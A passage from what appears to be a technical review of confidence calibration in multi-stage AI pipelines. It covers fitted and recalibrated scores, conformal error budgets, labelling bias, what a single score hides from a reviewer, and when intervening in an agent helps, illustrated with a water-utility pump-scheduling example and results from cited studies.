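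Strong signals can still offset a weak one because the formula adds them. With perfect retrieval and groundedness but a simulation signal of 0.5, the utility's weights give 0.52, slightly more than the simulation stage's success rate. A designer can reduce this problem by adding the lowest signal or the product of all the signals as another input. In tests by Ruchkin and colleagues, even plain logistic regression was at least as well calibrated as the product.

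### Recalibrating on held-out cases

A fitted model is often overconfident on new cases because its weights partly reflect chance patterns in the cases used to fit it. The standard precaution is to leave some cases out of the fitting and test the model on them.

1. Split the past cases at random into three groups.
2. Fit the weights on the first group.
3. Score the second group, and use its outcomes to learn a correction to the score.
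4. Measure calibration and discrimination on the third group.

Two corrections are common in step 3. Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, and replaces the model's log-odds z with az + b. Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of being right. It sorts the cases by score and merges neighbouring groups whenever the higher-scoring group was right less often.

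The table applies both to 100 held-out proposals, 20 at each score.

| Model's score | Right, out of 20 | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 0.36 | 0.425 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 0.53 | 0.425 |
| 0.8 | 13 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 16 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

Platt scaling gives a = 0.82 and b = −0.59 here. A score of 0.7 has log-odds of 0.85, which the scaling changes to 0.11, or a probability of 0.53. Isotonic regression merges the second and third rows because proposals with a score of 0.7 did slightly worse than those with 0.5. Of the 40 proposals in the merged rows, 17 were right, so both scores map to 0.425.

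The dip is probably due to chance, since a success rate from 20 cases has a standard error of about 0.11. Platt scaling smooths it out, while isotonic regression gives two groups the same score because of it. With thousands of cases, isotonic regression's flexibility becomes an advantage, because the true relationship may not have the shape Platt scaling assumes.

### Fitted scores in real systems

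*BITEM at the NTCIR-19 R2C2 Task* (Knafou, Mottin and colleagues, 2026) shows how a sensible formula can fail when nobody has fitted it to outcomes. In this shared task, research teams answered the same questions about films and gave each answer a confidence from 0 to 100. The BITEM team based its confidence on how many passages contained a claim that had passed an entailment check. When the pipeline ran once per question, this score had an AUROC of 0.463, slightly worse than chance. Of the 13 answers with a confidence below 50, 12 were right.

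Other signals from the same runs were more useful. The length of the longest stretch of reasoning predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.707. The team also wrote a rule that compared four runs and set the confidence to 100 if at least two had independently reached the chosen answer, 50 if several proposed answers without such agreement, and 0 if only one proposed an answer. The task's main measure is higher when confidence is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. The new rule scored 0.70, compared with 0.49 for the team's best official entry and 0.50 for a constant confidence of 50.

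The new confidences were still not calibrated. They averaged 77%, while 94% of the answers were right. Knafou and colleagues also designed the rule on the same 64 questions they used to test it, and only four of the rule's answers were wrong. They recommend fitting a regression to these signals on a separate set of questions.

#### A hand-made score with a fitted correction

Dixit and Pandey (2026), in *R2VC*, describe a system that checks claims against Wikipedia. It retrieves passages, has a language model write 16 candidate verdicts, and uses an entailment model to score each one:

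$$0.6E + 0.2C - 0.3\max(0, K - E) + 0.1L + 0.1A - 0.1(1 - V)$$

E is the strongest support for the claim in any passage, C is the average support in the six most supportive passages, and K is the strongest contradiction. L measures agreement between the two models' verdicts, A measures whether the candidate cites the most supportive passages, and V measures how closely a passage matches the claim's wording and numbers.

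Dixit and Pandey use this score as an input to a logistic regression rather than treating it as a probability. The regression, fitted on 10,000 held-out cases, has seven inputs, including the share of candidates that reached the same verdict. On FEVER, a separate collection of claims, this calibration step reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.0312 to 0.0125 and the Brier score from 0.161 to 0.083. Some of the improvement comes from better verdicts, because the calibrated score also helps choose between candidates, and accuracy rose from 77.5% to 84.7%.

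They then studied 250 errors by hand. Retrieval failures were the most common kind and had the highest confidence. Often the search had found a page about the wrong person or thing. The high confidence is unsurprising, since none of the seven inputs is a retrieval score and the entailment model compares the claim only with the passages it receives, so fitting cannot correct for poor retrieval.

#### Learning from a judge's reasoning

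*VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) fits a score using seven inputs from the written reasoning of a language-model judge that checks claims one by one before giving a verdict. Three inputs measure how many steps agree with the verdict, how one-sided the findings are, and how many of the judge's quotations appear in the source. The other four are simple counts, such as the number of hedging words. A logistic regression with Platt scaling combines the inputs.

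On three public benchmarks, the AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.91 for one judge model. The model's probability for its own verdict was useless on these benchmarks because it was above 0.999 in nearly every case. In the company's tests with a newer judge, sending 18% to 23% of verdicts to a person caught 71% to 88% of the errors on three factual checks.

Fitting is harder when errors are rare. On another check, the judge was right in 99.6% of 471 cases, so there were only about two errors to learn from. The ECE was 0.115. Since almost every verdict was right, most of that gap must come from scores that were too low.

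The learned weights also transferred poorly. On news summaries, weights learned from the company's data had an AUROC of only 0.517, compared with 0.662 for weights learned from the summaries themselves. Some errors are also not visible in the reasoning. In 59% of the judge's errors on FEVER, at least four-fifths of the steps agreed with the wrong verdict.

#### Using the whole run

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) also uses logistic regression, in a method called Holistic Trajectory Calibration. Its 48 inputs are drawn mainly from the probabilities that a language model assigns to each word it writes. They cover changes in these probabilities between steps, fluctuations within a step, the first and last steps, and the length of the run. One version includes a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful inputs to zero.

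The table compares this version with two simpler scores on short factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and very hard expert questions (HLE).

| Score | SimpleQA: ECE | SimpleQA: AUROC | GPQA: ECE | GPQA: AUROC | HLE: ECE | HLE: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.121 | 0.655 | 0.454 | 0.593 | 0.656 | 0.614 |
| Last step's probability, recalibrated | 0.071 | 0.698 | 0.139 | 0.610 | 0.436 | 0.628 |
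| Holistic Trajectory Calibration | 0.068 | 0.752 | 0.102 | 0.706 | 0.031 | 0.644 |

On the factual questions, recalibrating a single signal gave almost the same ECE as using the extra inputs, which mainly improved the ranking. On the hardest questions, the extra inputs nearly eliminated the calibration error, but the AUROC was still only 0.644.

The simpler recalibration in the second row was temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by one fitted number. It can pull a score of 0.9 towards 0.5 but not below 0.5, which may be why it did badly on HLE, where most answers were wrong. Platt scaling can move scores past 0.5 because it has a second fitted number, b.

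Adding inputs can cause overfitting, but a simple model limits it. When trained on only 100 to 400 SimpleQA runs, the logistic regression had a lower average error than neural networks and other flexible models, and its results varied much less.

### Carrying uncertainty from step to step

Some methods track how doubt about an early step affects later ones. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, do this with entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a choice is. For two steps with outputs Y₁ and Y₂,

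$$H(Y_2) = H(Y_2 \mid Y_1) + I(Y_1; Y_2)$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains at step two once step one is settled. The second, called mutual information, is the uncertainty that comes from step one. Suppose the utility's assistant is equally likely to pick either of two pump manuals, and each manual always leads to its own distinct draft. Once the assistant has picked a manual, it seems certain of its draft, so the first term is 0. But the second term is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

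Calculating the inherited part exactly would require exploring every path a run could take. UProp estimates it by sampling ten runs, with ten alternative decisions at each step, and measuring how much the alternatives differ. On Linux operating system tasks, its average AUROC over five models was 0.771, compared with 0.748 for the best simpler method.

UProp measures how much the model's decisions vary, so a model that makes the same mistake every time gets a low value. The value can also exceed 1. For both reasons, it is not a probability of error, but it could still be a useful input to a fitted model.

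PropUQ-MAS, by contrast, is meant to produce a probability. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, designed it for groups of language-model agents that read each other's messages. The chance that agent v is wrong is

$$r_v = 1 - (1 - u_v)\prod_p (1 - \alpha_{pv}\, r_p)$$

Here $u_v$ is the chance that the agent makes a mistake of its own, $r_p$ is the chance that an earlier agent p is wrong, and $\alpha_{pv}$ is the chance that v accepts p's message if it is wrong. In one example, three agents solve a maths problem about painters and a fourth summarizes their work. The three have error chances of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.05, and the summarizer's acceptance scores for them are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The summarizer's own error chance is only 0.10, but the formula gives

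$$1 - 0.90 \times 0.82 \times 0.73 \times 0.985 \approx 0.47$$

The final answer was in fact wrong, because the summarizer followed the first two agents.

The score of 0.47 can be read as a probability only if the agents' error estimates and self-reported acceptance scores are accurate and their errors are independent. Here the errors were not independent, because the first two agents both wrongly divided by the number of painters. If every agent in a simple chain accepts everything, the formula becomes the product of the agents' separate chances of being right, so it has the same weakness as multiplying stage confidences.

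The acceptance scores are informative. When an earlier agent was wrong, the next agent repeated the error 5% of the time in the lowest band of scores and 97% in the highest. For intermediate agents, PropUQ-MAS improved AUROC by an average of 6.1% relative to the agents' own uncertainty scores. But Liu and colleagues evaluate how well PropUQ-MAS ranks outputs, so these results don't show that a score of 0.47 is a calibrated probability. They note that recalibration would usually require labelled data.

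### Conformal guarantees

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee about a range or set of answers instead of a confidence score. Suppose the utility has predicted the lowest pressure on 99 past nights and later measured it. It ranks the 99 errors from smallest to largest, and the 90th is 6 pounds per square inch (psi). If tonight's prediction is 24 psi, the range is 18 to 30 psi.

If tonight is like the past nights, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined list, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds however the errors are distributed and however poor the simulator is, though a poor simulator produces a wider range. The required condition, called exchangeability, is that the order of the nights carries no information, and a heatwave would violate it.

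#### Dividing an error budget

A pipeline that retrieves documents and then drafts an answer can split its permitted errors between the two stages. For example, if the utility wants to miss the right schedule at most 10% of the time, it could allow 4% for retrieval and 6% for drafting.

1. For each of 99 past requests, staff record how far down the search results they had to go before the documents were sufficient. If the 96th smallest number is 12, the assistant keeps the top 12 documents.
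2. On a separate set of requests for which the top 12 documents were sufficient, staff record how many drafts the model had to write before one was right. They choose a number of drafts that covers 94% of these cases in the same way.

The chance of missing the right schedule is then at most

$$P(\text{retrieval fails}) + P(\text{retrieval succeeds, no draft is right}) \le 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10$$

This holds even if failures at the two stages are related, but the engineer may have to choose from several schedules. If the right schedule is missing from more than 6% of even the longest lists of drafts, the target cannot be met.

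Each added stage weakens the guarantee. Kotte's thresholds allowed each of three stages to fail 10% of the time, which guarantees only that the whole pipeline will run without a failure at least 70% of the time. Raising that to 90% would have required limiting each stage's failure rate to about 3.3%.

Gong, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence Calibration for Systems with Cascaded Predictive Modules*, use a similar budget when a team has test data for each stage but none for the whole pipeline. Let U be the change in the final output caused by errors in the first stage, and W the second stage's error when its input is perfect. The total error is at most U + W. If Q with a subscript means the value that an error stays below with that probability, then

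$$Q_{0.90}(\text{total}) \le \min_{0.90 \le \beta \le 1}\bigl[Q_{\beta}(U) + Q_{1.90-\beta}(W)\bigr]$$

Setting β to 0.96 allows 4% for the first stage and 6% for the second. The method tries every split and keeps the one with the narrowest range.

The test used a system that estimates depth in photographs of rooms and then predicts how much two views overlap. The target was 90% coverage.

| Data used for calibration | Coverage | Average width |
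|---|---|---|
| Second stage only | 27.5% | 0.33 |
| Each stage separately, with an error budget | 99.6% | 1.50 |
| The same, using groups of similar cases | 90.8% | 1.22 |
| Whole pipeline | 90.9% | 1.14 |

Calibrating only the second stage failed badly because that stage was tested on perfect inputs, while its real inputs contained the first stage's errors. The other methods reached the target, but their ranges were so wide that they rule out very little, since an overlap ratio normally lies between 0 and 1.

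A conformal guarantee is also an average over cases. A method that covers 99% of ordinary nights and 81% of hot ones meets a 90% target if the two are equally common, but an engineer working on a hot night gets less than the target coverage.

### Where the labels come from

All of these methods need cases with known outcomes. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, conjectures that no system can prove its confidence score is calibrated without labelled data from outside. There is no formal proof yet, but the intuition is that two pipelines could produce identical signals while one is right far more often, and no one could tell from the signals which one it was.

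Labels can be wrong too. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each run had succeeded, and it agreed with human experts 90% to 95% of the time. A score fitted to such labels predicts the model's judgment, which may differ from whether the run actually succeeded.

A more serious problem is that organizations often label only the cases they escalate. Suppose a pipeline handles 1,000 cases, escalates the 200 with the lowest scores and releases the rest. Reviewers find that 120 of the 200 are right. If 760 of the released cases are also right, the overall success rate is 88%, but the rate among the labelled cases is 60%.

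Logistic regression can partly correct for this, because it estimates the chance of success at each combination of signals. But there are no labelled cases above the threshold, so its scores there are extrapolations. Accuracy matters most for those cases because nobody checks them. If reviewers also choose cases by instinct or because of a complaint, the estimates can be biased below the threshold as well.

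The remedy is a random audit. If reviewers check a random 5% of the released cases, they will see about 40, of which about 38 will be right. Each audited case represents 20 released ones, so it should have 20 times the weight of an escalated case when the model is fitted. The estimate of the overall success rate is then (120 + 20 × 38) / 1,000, or 88%.

In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026) used a language model to choose or write the reference answers for a test of software that extracts information from clinical-trial documents. Human experts confirmed 35 of the 40 decisions in which the model was least confident, and all 24 in a random sample of the rest. Checking only the least confident decisions would have suggested an error rate of 12.5% for the whole set.

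The random sample was too small to show how much better the other decisions were. If 12% of those decisions had been wrong, a sample of 24 would still have contained no errors about 5% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than 1% were wrong would take about 300 error-free cases.

This problem is harder for the utility. Its gauges record outcomes only for schedules that run, and the schedules the engineer rejects never do. A random audit would mean running some of those rejected schedules, which no utility should do, so staff would have to rely on expert judgement for them.

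### When a stage is replaced

A fitted score is calibrated to the pipeline that produced the training cases. Suppose the utility installs a new search model that finds the same documents but gives them similarity scores that are 0.1 lower. Tonight's log-odds fall from 1.0 to 0.6, and the combined score falls from 0.73 to 0.65. If the escalation threshold is 0.7, the proposal now goes to the engineer, although it is no riskier than before.

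Staff could fix that example by adding 0.1 to the new scores. A search model that makes different mistakes is harder to correct for. If the new model tends to return convincing manuals for the wrong pump, groundedness will still be high, but it will no longer predict a correct answer as well as it did in the training cases. The experiment by Gong and colleagues shows how badly calibration can fail when a stage receives inputs unlike those used to calibrate it, although the experiment did not replace a stage.

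The utility can rerun the new pipeline on old requests to get new signals, but if the assistant proposes a different schedule this time, nobody knows whether that schedule would have worked. The utility may have to send every proposal to the engineer until it has enough new outcomes to refit the score.

### Good calibration overall can hide overconfidence

A score that is calibrated overall can still be wrong for an important group of cases, even when nothing has changed. Suppose an agent gives a confidence of 0.8 at every step of a long task. It is right on 90% of steps in the first half and 70% in the second, so it is right on 80% overall and the ECE is zero. But it is overconfident by 10 percentage points in the second half, when earlier mistakes may be difficult to undo. Lin and colleagues address this with a calibration metric for the whole trajectory, which can reveal late overconfidence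 that pooling the steps would hide.

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) raises a related objection to ordinary ECE, which is that a single failed step can ruin a run even if the confidence in every other step was justified. It therefore compares each run's outcome with one confidence for the whole run, using either the last step's confidence or the average or lowest across all steps.

A pipeline that gives one score per run can have the same problem. A schedule that passes the simulator on the first attempt may be more reliable than one that passes on the fifth, even if both score 0.8. The utility can add the number of attempts as an input to the model and check calibration separately for each number. It should do the same for ordinary and hot nights. But with five possible numbers of attempts and two kinds of night, 1,000 labelled outcomes are split into ten groups that average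 only 100 cases each. The groups for late attempts on hot nights, where a reliable score would help the engineer most, will probably be among the smallest.

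## What a single score cannot tell the reviewer

Suppose the utility's combined score is now perfectly calibrated, so that 70% of the proposals scored 0.7 are correct. The third premise is that this probability is all the engineer needs.

Reducing the stage signals to one number can lose information about whether the schedule is right and about which stage is in doubt. Better fitting can recover the first kind of information, but the reviewer still can't tell from a single probability which stage to check.

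### Whether the result is right

Foster and Hart split the Brier score into calibration error and refinement. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado go further and split refinement into two parts. Let S be the score, C the fraction of cases with that score that are right, Q the chance that a case is right given all its stage signals, and Y the outcome. With E for the average over all cases,

$$E[(S-Y)^2] = \underbrace{E[(S-C)^2]}_{\text{miscalibration}} + \underbrace{E[(C-Q)^2]}_{\text{information loss}} + \underbrace{E[Q(1-Q)]}_{\text{irreducible uncertainty}}$$

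In the earlier example, half the cases have a 0.9 chance of success, half have a 0.1 chance, and every case gets a calibrated score of 0.5. Each score is 0.4 away from the true chance, so the information loss is 0.4², or 0.16. The irreducible uncertainty is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the Brier score is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. Nearly two-thirds of that comes from information the designer had but discarded.

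Now suppose the designer had shown 0.7 for every case and then recalibrated.

| Score shown | Miscalibration | Information loss | Irreducible uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for every case | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 for every case, after recalibration | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 or 0.1, using the signals | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Recalibration removes only the miscalibration. It uses only the score, so it must assign the same new value to all cases with the same score. The best such value is C, and the gap between C and Q remains.

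Charpentier and Fernandes Machado confirmed this on synthetic data, where they knew the true probabilities. They compared a model with one input, a model with two inputs, and a score restricted to a few values. For all three, recalibration brought miscalibration close to zero but left information loss almost unchanged. Adding the second input reduced information loss considerably, and restricting the score to a few values increased it.

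In a real pipeline nobody knows Q, but the utility could estimate it by fitting a flexible model to all the stage signals. The average squared difference between that model's output and the recalibrated combined score then estimates the information loss. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the model, and a model fitted to few cases could fit chance patterns that would then be counted as lost information.

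The third term is irreducible only for someone limited to these signals. A new pressure gauge in a doubtful district would give the utility another signal, which might reduce the uncertainty.

The formula gives zero information loss when the score always determines Q. A regression fitted to all the stage signals estimates Q itself, and with enough data and a suitable model it can come close. This is a strong point in favour of a fitted score, which can be as good a guide to whether the schedule is right as the full set of signals.

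### Which stage is in doubt

Suppose the utility has such a score, and two equally common kinds of proposal both get 0.7. In one kind, retrieval is weak, and the assistant may have used the manual for the wrong pump. In the other, the simulation is doubtful because the evening is hotter than any that staff have tested.

The engineer has time for one repair before the schedule takes effect. They can find the right manual and have the assistant redraft the schedule, or correct the simulation and adjust the schedule to match. The right repair raises the chance of success to 0.95, and the wrong one leaves it unchanged.

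| Stage in doubt | No repair | Repair retrieval | Repair simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Simulation | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

An engineer who sees only the score has to guess which stage is in doubt. Half the guesses are right, so the average chance of success is (0.95 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.825. An engineer who knows the stage has a 0.95 chance. Over 200 such proposals, guessing leads to 25 more bad schedules on average.

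This difference doesn't affect any measure of calibration. Both kinds of proposal have a 0.7 chance of being right, so the miscalibration and information loss in the formula are zero. The Brier score is 0.21 and discrimination is the same whether or not the stage is known. These measures compare scores with outcomes, and the outcome doesn't include where the fault is.

A different measure does register it. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, study systems that watch over language-model agents and decide when to step in. They define the value that a decision-maker loses by seeing only a summary of a case. If $U_a$ is the expected benefit of action a given everything known about the case, the loss is

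$$E\bigl[\max_a U_a\bigr] - E\Bigl[\max_a E[U_a \mid S]\Bigr]$$

The first term is the average benefit when the decision-maker picks the best action for each case. The second is the average benefit when they must pick one action for all cases with the same score. For the engineer, the loss is 0.95 − 0.825 = 0.125. The loss is zero only if the score is always enough to identify a best action.

The loss depends on the mix of cases. If 90% of the proposals scoring 0.7 had weak retrieval, an engineer who always repaired retrieval would get 0.925, and knowing the stage would add only 0.025. If the engineer had time for both repairs, having only the score would lead to some wasted work but no additional bad schedules.

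#### Matched and mismatched repairs

The example assumes that the wrong repair does nothing. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested something similar on language-model agents in *Diagnosis Before Recovery*. They studied failures on three kinds of task, identified the main cause for each, and chose repairs to match.

- In ALFWorld, the simulated household, agents often tried actions that were impossible at that moment. The repair gave them a ranked shortlist of possible actions.
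- In AppWorld, where agents complete tasks across several apps, they often lacked the right procedure. The repair supplied instructions.
- In a financial data task, answers often broke strict formatting rules. The repair supplied worked examples.

The researchers then compared these repairs with a generic playbook and with repairs that did not suit the diagnosis. The table gives the success rate or accuracy.

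| Task | Matched repair | Generic playbook | Mismatched repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 91.9% | 52.2% | 52.2% |
| AppWorld | 70.2% | 61.9% | 64.9% |
| Financial data | 94.5% | 80.5% | 37.8% |

The mismatched repair did not help on the financial task, since the model scored 38.0% without any repair. It may have helped a little in ALFWorld, where the agent succeeded 40.1% of the time without a repair. The AppWorld differences are smaller, and their confidence intervals overlap.

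These results suggest that the choice of repair matters a great deal. They do not show that stage signals can identify the right repair for a single case, because Wang and colleagues made one diagnosis for each kind of task.

A diagnosis without a repair also did not help. In a separate ALFWorld test, agents given only the diagnosis succeeded 38.8% of the time, compared with 39.6% for agents given nothing. Similarly, a low retrieval signal would not help the engineer if the utility had no better manual.

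### The components of PROBE's score

PROBE, Cisco's pipeline for diagnosing Wi-Fi faults, shows how a combined score can hide the source of a problem. Henry and colleagues calculate the score as

$$\text{Score} = 0.75\,(0.4E + 0.3F + 0.3V) + 0.25A$$

All four components lie between 0 and 1.

- E is evidence validity. It is the share of cited frames (units of recorded traffic) that exist in the recording, multiplied by the share of evidence items that the model marked as supporting its verdict.
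- F is the average overlap between the frames that different runs considered most important.
- V is the share of runs that gave the most common verdict.
- A is agreement between the two models that propose diagnoses. Half of it depends on whether their verdicts match, and half on how much their key frames overlap.

Very different cases can get the same score. Suppose A is 0 for two recordings. In one, all three runs agree completely, but none of the evidence is valid, so the score is 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. In the other, all the evidence is valid, but only two of the three runs share a verdict and no two share a key frame. The score is also 0.45, from 0.75 × (0.4 + 0.2). A reviewer should check the cited frames in the first recording and compare the competing diagnoses in the second.

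In the published tests, 92 of the 103 cases scored below 0.5. (A recording that two experts had reviewed counted as two cases.) Of the score's components, evidence validity was low in all 92 cases, while agreement between the models was low in 65% of them and agreement between runs was low in 65% to 72%. Henry and colleagues traced the low evidence validity to the prompt, which did not reliably lead the model to mark evidence as supporting any verdict other than a failure. The remedy was to correct the prompt, which reviewing individual diagnoses would not have done. Someone who saw only the combined scores might have concluded instead that most of the cases were hard to diagnose.

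The same fault helps explain why no score reached the acceptance threshold of 0.70. The average was 0.293. If E is 0.2, for example, the other components need a weighted average of 0.91 for the score to reach 0.70.

The score was also a poor guide to whether a diagnosis was right, with an AUROC of 0.55 before reconciliation and 0.41 after it. Henry and colleagues say this is because the runs often agreed on the same wrong verdict, which raised the score, and because reconciliation left only four errors, too few for a reliable test. The formula contains no signal from the reconciliation stage, even though that stage writes the final diagnosis.

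Henry and colleagues suggest treating a low score as a sign of a difficult recording rather than a wrong diagnosis. This is plausible, but they do not compare the score with an independent rating of difficulty, and the prompt fault lowered the scores for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Whatever the score, PROBE sends a case to a person if the most common verdict among the runs differs from the final diagnosis.

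### When a probability is enough

The best argument for a single score comes from a rule that Chow published in 1970. Suppose the only choice is to accept a result or send it for review. Accepting a wrong result has a cost of 1, and a review has a fixed cost of λ, which includes any errors that the reviewer misses. Accepting a result that is right with probability p has an expected cost of 1 − p, so the cheapest policy is to accept when

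$$p \ge 1 - \lambda$$

For example, if a bad schedule costs the utility \$10,000 and a review costs \$500, λ is 0.05 and the threshold is 0.95. A proposal scoring 0.7 has an expected cost of \$3,000 if it takes effect without review. That cost is the same whether retrieval or simulation is in doubt, so the stage doesn't affect the decision.

Chow's rule justifies a single score for a simple gate. If the score is a calibrated probability that already uses all the information in the stage signals, and the penalty for each outcome is fixed, adding those signals to the rule would not improve its decisions.

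That condition matters because the rule makes the best use of whatever score it receives, even a poor one. Take the population with chances of 0.9 and 0.1, and let λ, the loss from reviewing a case, be 0.2. With the accurate probabilities, the gate accepts the 0.9 half at an expected loss of 0.1 and sends the rest to review at a loss of 0.2, for an average of 0.15. With a calibrated score of 0.5 for everything, it sends every case to review, for an average loss of 0.2.

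### Choosing between several actions

An engineer can usually do more than approve or reject the schedule. They can also search for another manual, rerun the simulation, or run the schedule for an hour and watch the gauges. To choose, they need an estimate of how much each option would help.

Lin and colleagues call this the intervention advantage. For an action i and a history h, meaning everything the pipeline has done and observed so far, it is

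$$A_i(h) = E[U \mid \text{do } i,\, h] - E[U \mid \text{continue},\, h]$$

U is the benefit of the final result. Suppose each repair in the earlier example uses resources equivalent to 0.05. For a proposal with weak retrieval, the advantage of repairing retrieval is 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20, and that of repairing the simulation is −0.05. For a proposal with a doubtful simulation, the two values are reversed, but the score is 0.7 in both cases.

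Chow's rule is a special case in which sending a result for review is the only alternative and has a fixed payoff. The advantage of a review then always rises with the risk of failure, so a threshold on risk finds the right cases. Lin and colleagues point out that this relationship may not hold for agents, because some errors are much easier to undo than others. Opening the wrong file is usually harmless, but an email to the wrong person cannot be unsent. Similarly, two schedules could have the same chance of being wrong, but the utility can correct one that wastes electricity by the next morning, while one that empties the tank overnight may leave a hospital without water.

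Whether an error is recoverable also depends on timing and the available actions. *RESCUE* (2026) measured this for robots. Among 14 failures with a clear last point of recovery, that point came at a median of step 44 out of 220. When the robot later dropped an object, the last chance to recover typically came 34 steps before the drop. Alarms often came too late, but giving the robot more ways to recover substantially changed which failures it could avoid.

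#### The same risk, different best actions

Zhang and colleagues tested how much these differences matter. They replayed ALFWorld attempts up to a chosen step, then tried three actions from the same point: letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert program, and quitting. This showed which action would have been best in each case.

They also trained a score to predict whether the agent would fail if it continued. The score was fairly good, with an AUROC of 0.74 and a calibration error of 0.06. But when it exceeded 0.7, handing over was best 46% of the time and quitting was best 48% of the time. The expert could still rescue some of these attempts, while others were already lost. Both kinds were mixed throughout the upper part of the scale, so no threshold could separate them.

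Platt scaling cut the calibration error of another score, based on the agent's confidence, from 0.463 to 0.006, but the quality of the decisions did not change.

The researchers measured decision quality as regret, the difference in benefit between the best action and the chosen one. In one comparison, they kept the inputs, model type and decision rule the same and changed only what the score predicted.

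| What the score predicted | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent would fail | 0.513 |
| The benefit of letting the agent continue | 0.451 |
| The benefit of handing over | 0.094 |
| The benefits of both, as two numbers | 0.069 |

The third row complicates the case against single scores, because one number led to good decisions there. That number estimated the benefit of a particular action instead of the chance of failure, and it worked with one kind of intervention. An engineer choosing between two repairs would need an estimate for each, or enough information about the stages to judge for themselves.

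The advantage persisted in a live test on 300 new tasks, where a stronger language model replaced the perfect expert. A controller that learned from the results of interventions handed over 35% of the tasks and succeeded on 45%, while one that relied on the failure score handed over 48% and succeeded on 37%. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the only intervention was to have the same model check its answer and try again. All the decisions were automatic, so the experiments do not show how well a person would use the same information.

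#### When stepping in does harm

An intervention can also spoil a result that would have been right. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, describe this trade-off with three numbers. Let f be the failure rate without intervention, r the share of failures that intervention fixes, and d the share of successes that it ruins. The change in the success rate is

$$f r - (1-f)\,d$$

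which is positive only if f is greater than d / (r + d).

Vasudev and colleagues trained a model that predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted a failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or warned the agent. On questions that require facts from several documents, these interventions lowered one agent's success rate from 64% to between 35% and 39%. Two other agents did slightly worse or about the same.

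Recalibrating the predictions did not solve the problem. For the agent with the large drop, this is weak evidence, because recalibration barely changed the predictions. For another agent, recalibration more than halved the calibration error, from 0.355 to 0.150, but the success rate with the undo method was 68.7%, compared with 70.3% both before recalibration and with no intervention.

Intervention helped a little in ALFWorld, where failure was much more common. In a pilot with 50 tasks, one agent failed 89% of the time. The interventions fixed about 12% of failures but ruined about 56% of successes. The break-even failure rate was therefore 82%, and the formula predicted a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best statistically significant gain was 2.8 points.

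The same calculation applies to an engineer who adjusts pump times by hand. Suppose these adjustments ruin 10% of good schedules. They fix 50% of bad schedules if the simulation was the problem, but only 10% if the assistant used the wrong manual. For a proposal scoring 0.7, adjusting the times raises the chance of success by 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.08 if the simulation is in doubt, but lowers it by 0.04 if retrieval is in doubt. The engineer should therefore adjust the times only in the first case, although the score is 0.7 in both.

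### What the reviewer already knows

Chow's rule also treats a review as equally useful for every case. Real reviewers are better at finding some errors than others. Research on learning to defer allows for this. Lin and colleagues explain that the best policy sends a case to the expert when

$$\text{expected loss of the system} > \text{expected loss of the expert} + \text{cost of asking}$$

Choosing cases by how much a review would help can give different results from choosing those with the lowest scores. Suppose the engineer catches 90% of errors caused by retrieving the wrong manual but only 10% of errors in the hydraulic simulation, and that proposals scoring 0.7 are wrong 30% of the time. Reviewing 100 such proposals prevents 27 bad schedules if the doubt is about retrieval, but only 3 if it is about the simulation. If a review costs one-twentieth as much as a bad schedule, those 100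 reviews cost as much as 5 bad schedules. The review is therefore worthwhile for the retrieval cases, while the simulation cases need a hydraulics specialist or a better model. A score threshold of 0.95 would send both kinds to the same engineer.

Reviewers also have information that the pipeline lacks. Suppose the engineer has visited the pump house and can confirm that the assistant used the right manual. This should raise the chance of success to about 0.95 if the score of 0.7 was due to weak retrieval, but the chance is still 0.7 if the score was due to the simulation.

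If the two kinds of proposal are equally common and the engineer sees only the combined score, their best estimate of the chance of success is 0.825 for every proposal. That is too low for half of the proposals and too high for the other half. If the engineer approves schedules only when the chance of success is at least 0.9, they will reject all of them, including the half with a 0.95 chance.

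## How people act on a displayed confidence score

The fourth premise is that reviewers use the score well. For the engineer, that means approving schedules that are right and rejecting those that are wrong. Over-reliance means following an AI system when it is wrong, and under-reliance means ignoring it when it is right. Most experiments measure both by asking people for an answer, showing them the AI's answer, and letting them change their own.

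### Following the score without deciding better

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to guess whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than \$50,000 a year. Workers saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation. They made a guess, then chose between their own answer and the AI's. Half of them also saw a well-calibrated confidence score, stated as how many times out of 10 the AI is right about similar people. After each of the 40 cases, they learned who had been right. Workers earned 5 cents for each right final answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

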